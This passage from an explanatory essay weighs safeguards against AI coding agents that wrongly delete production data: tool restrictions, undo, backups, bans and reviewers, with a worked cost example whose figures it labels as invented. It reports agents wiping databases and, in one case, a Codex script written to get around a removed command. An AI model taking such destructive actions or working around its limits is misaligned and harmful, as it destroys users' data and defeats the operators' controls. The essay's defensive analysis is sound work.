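A toolmaker can also remove the dangerous operation from the tool, as Prisma did with the reset command that wiped databases. Sketch's clipboard is a weaker safeguard because the model doesn't have to use it. This kind of change makes the mistake less likely for everyone who uses the tool, including people who have never read about an incident.

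Removing the unsafe option seems to matter more than providing a safe one. Some of the replicas included a safe way to do the job, such as a command that ran the tests on a temporary database, but the models still caused harm in 67% to 100% of runs. When Wang and colleagues named the safe command in the task, the rate fell to between 17% and 60%, still too high to be safe. Sketch's developers were therefore right to tell the model explicitly to use the clipboard.

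Removing the operation is a stronger action, like a hose connector that fits only the right tank. But it mainly prevents accidents, where the agent is only trying to clear an error. An agent trying to delete the data can write its own tool, like the Codex script in the story Grigorev told Rootly.

### Undo and independent backups

An undo keeps the data for a while after a deletion, and an independent backup survives the deletion of everything else. Neither restricts what the agent can do. Railway's soft delete, Grigorev's nightly copies and Replit's database history are ways to recover from the wrong deletions that will sometimes still go through.

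This dealt with the worst part of three of the five cases. Lemkin, Grigorev and Jer Crane all got their data back because a copy existed, though Grigorev and Crane hadn't known about theirs. The changes they or their suppliers made afterwards mostly let customers plan for recovery rather than rely on luck.

Railway's soft delete is in the stronger grade because nobody has to set it up or remember it. Backups that a team runs itself are intermediate because someone has to notice when they stop working. Grigorev's restore test detects some of those failures automatically.

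An undo also reverses only some kinds of harm. Ten of the harmful incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue disclosed data to people who shouldn't have had it. A grace period can't reverse a disclosure, or an outage that has already kept customers from checking out. Teams may also give agents more freedom once they believe everything is reversible. Abdelwahab describes Railway's philosophy as making every action undoable, though wiped volumes are still an exception.

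### Bans, abandonment and blame

None of the five stopped using agents after their incidents. Lemkin came closest when he publicly vowed never to trust Replit again, but he was back on the platform the next day. Crane was still "bullish" on the technology the following Wednesday, Leib reported. Sketch's developers went on to build another coding agent.

Amazon was pressing its staff to use more AI, although more than a dozen current and former employees told The Guardian that this was hurting productivity, according to American Banker's *Amazon's vibe coding went awry. There are lessons for bankers*.

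Grigorev announced a ban on agents running Terraform in alexeyondata. The ban was narrower and more serious, but it is unclear how long it lasted. It gets an intermediate grade because the software enforces it only until he changes a setting.

Well-documented examples of companies giving up coding agents entirely are hard to find, and a company that quietly stopped would have little reason to announce it. In August 2026, antipurist asked readers of the forum Hacker News for examples in *Do you know of any company that went back to hand-written code?* The post mentions many companies that had gone from using AI for everything to limiting budgets and approved uses. Partial retreats may therefore be fairly common, but one forum user's impression is weak evidence.

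A complete, enforced ban on agents would be a stronger action against the harm they do. But it wouldn't fix the other conditions, which people can also trigger by hand, as a Railway customer apparently did. If a team bans agents but keeps a role with too many permissions, a person can still cause the same accident.

Some organisations remove the developer instead. An Indian AI startup fired a developer after they released AI-generated code that broke production, although the company had strongly encouraged staff to use AI coding tools (OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026), an AI-written summary of news reports). The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, similarly blames the Amazon outages on "the engineer who lets the tool run wild". It is reasonable to hold the developer responsible, but removing them is one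 of the weakest responses because the next developer inherits the same tools, encouragement and lack of oversight.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's agent wrongly deletes production data twice a year. Each deletion costs $50,000, of which $10,000 comes from the interruption and $40,000 from the lost data. With no safeguards, the company expects to lose $100,000 a year. These numbers, and those in the table, are invented.

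Half of the wrong deletions look obviously wrong to a reviewer, who catches 80% of them. The other half look reasonable, as Grigorev's did, and the reviewer catches 10% of those.

| Safeguard | Invented assumption | Wrong deletions a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2 | $100,000 |
| Better model | Makes half as many errors | 1 | $50,000 |
| One reviewer | Catches 80% of obvious errors and 10% of the others | 1.1 | $55,000 |
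| No production access | The agent finds another route 5% of the time | 0.1 | $5,000 |
| 48-hour undo | Saves the data nine times in ten but not the interruption | 2 | $28,000 |

The undo reduces losses more than the reviewer or the improved model does, even though it prevents no deletions. With the undo, each deletion costs $10,000 for the interruption plus an average of $4,000 for data that nobody restores in time.

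A second reviewer with the same training and information would reduce the yearly loss by $12,500, to $42,500. Together, the two reviewers would let through 4% of the obvious wrong deletions (0.2 × 0.2) and 81% of the reasonable-looking ones (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.85 deletions a year. Multiplying the first reviewer's overall miss rate of 55% by itself gives a miss rate of about 30% and a loss of $30,250. That overestimates the saving by a factor of about two because it assumes the reviewers make their mistakes independently, when they miss the same deletions. Even ten such reviewers would let through about a third of the wrong deletions that look reasonable.

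In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers stopped six of those, but would have stopped about 16 if they had been as likely to refuse them as any others. Because the testers also accepted most of the commands the reviewer missed, adding human review to the automatic check would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110.

Adding a safeguard that fails for a different reason is better than adding a second reviewer. An undo fails when nobody notices the loss within 48 hours, which has little to do with how convincing the command looked. With one reviewer and the undo, the expected loss would be $15,400, far less than with two reviewers.

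The ranking depends on the assumptions, though. If a forgotten token gives the agent another route half the time, removing its official access saves no more than halving its errors would. If the interruption costs $40,000 and the lost data only $10,000, as might happen at an online shop, the undo leaves a loss of $82,000 and becomes the worst of the four safeguards. A company that depends on being online needs to spend more of its money on prevention.

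### What a small team can afford

The example ignores what the safeguards cost. For a project with one maintainer, the cost may well decide the matter.

In another invented case, a wrong deletion happens once every five years and costs $10,000, including $8,000 for lost data. The expected loss is $2,000 a year. Separate cloud accounts would prevent 95% of it but take 60 hours a year to run, or $3,000 at $50 an hour. Independent backups cost $600 a year including upkeep and recover the data nine times in ten, which cuts the expected loss to $560. Once the backups exist, the separate accounts can save at most another $532 a year. On these figures, Grigorev was right to pay for backups and decline the accounts.

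Small teams can still take some of the stronger actions in the hierarchy. Deletion protection, for example, takes a few minutes to turn on, while reading prompts, a weaker action, takes about 37 hours a year for a developer who answers 60 a day at ten seconds each. An action's strength is only loosely related to the effort it takes, so a small team can start with the enforced limits that take little effort and leave the more demanding ones until an incident could do it more harm.

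Expected losses can also understate a risk. A company with $30,000 in the bank can't treat a one-in-ten chance of losing $200,000 as a $20,000 expense, because it wouldn't survive the loss. Some of the losses also fall on others, such as the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS. A small supplier that counts only its own costs will buy less protection than its customers would want, and they usually can't check what it bought.
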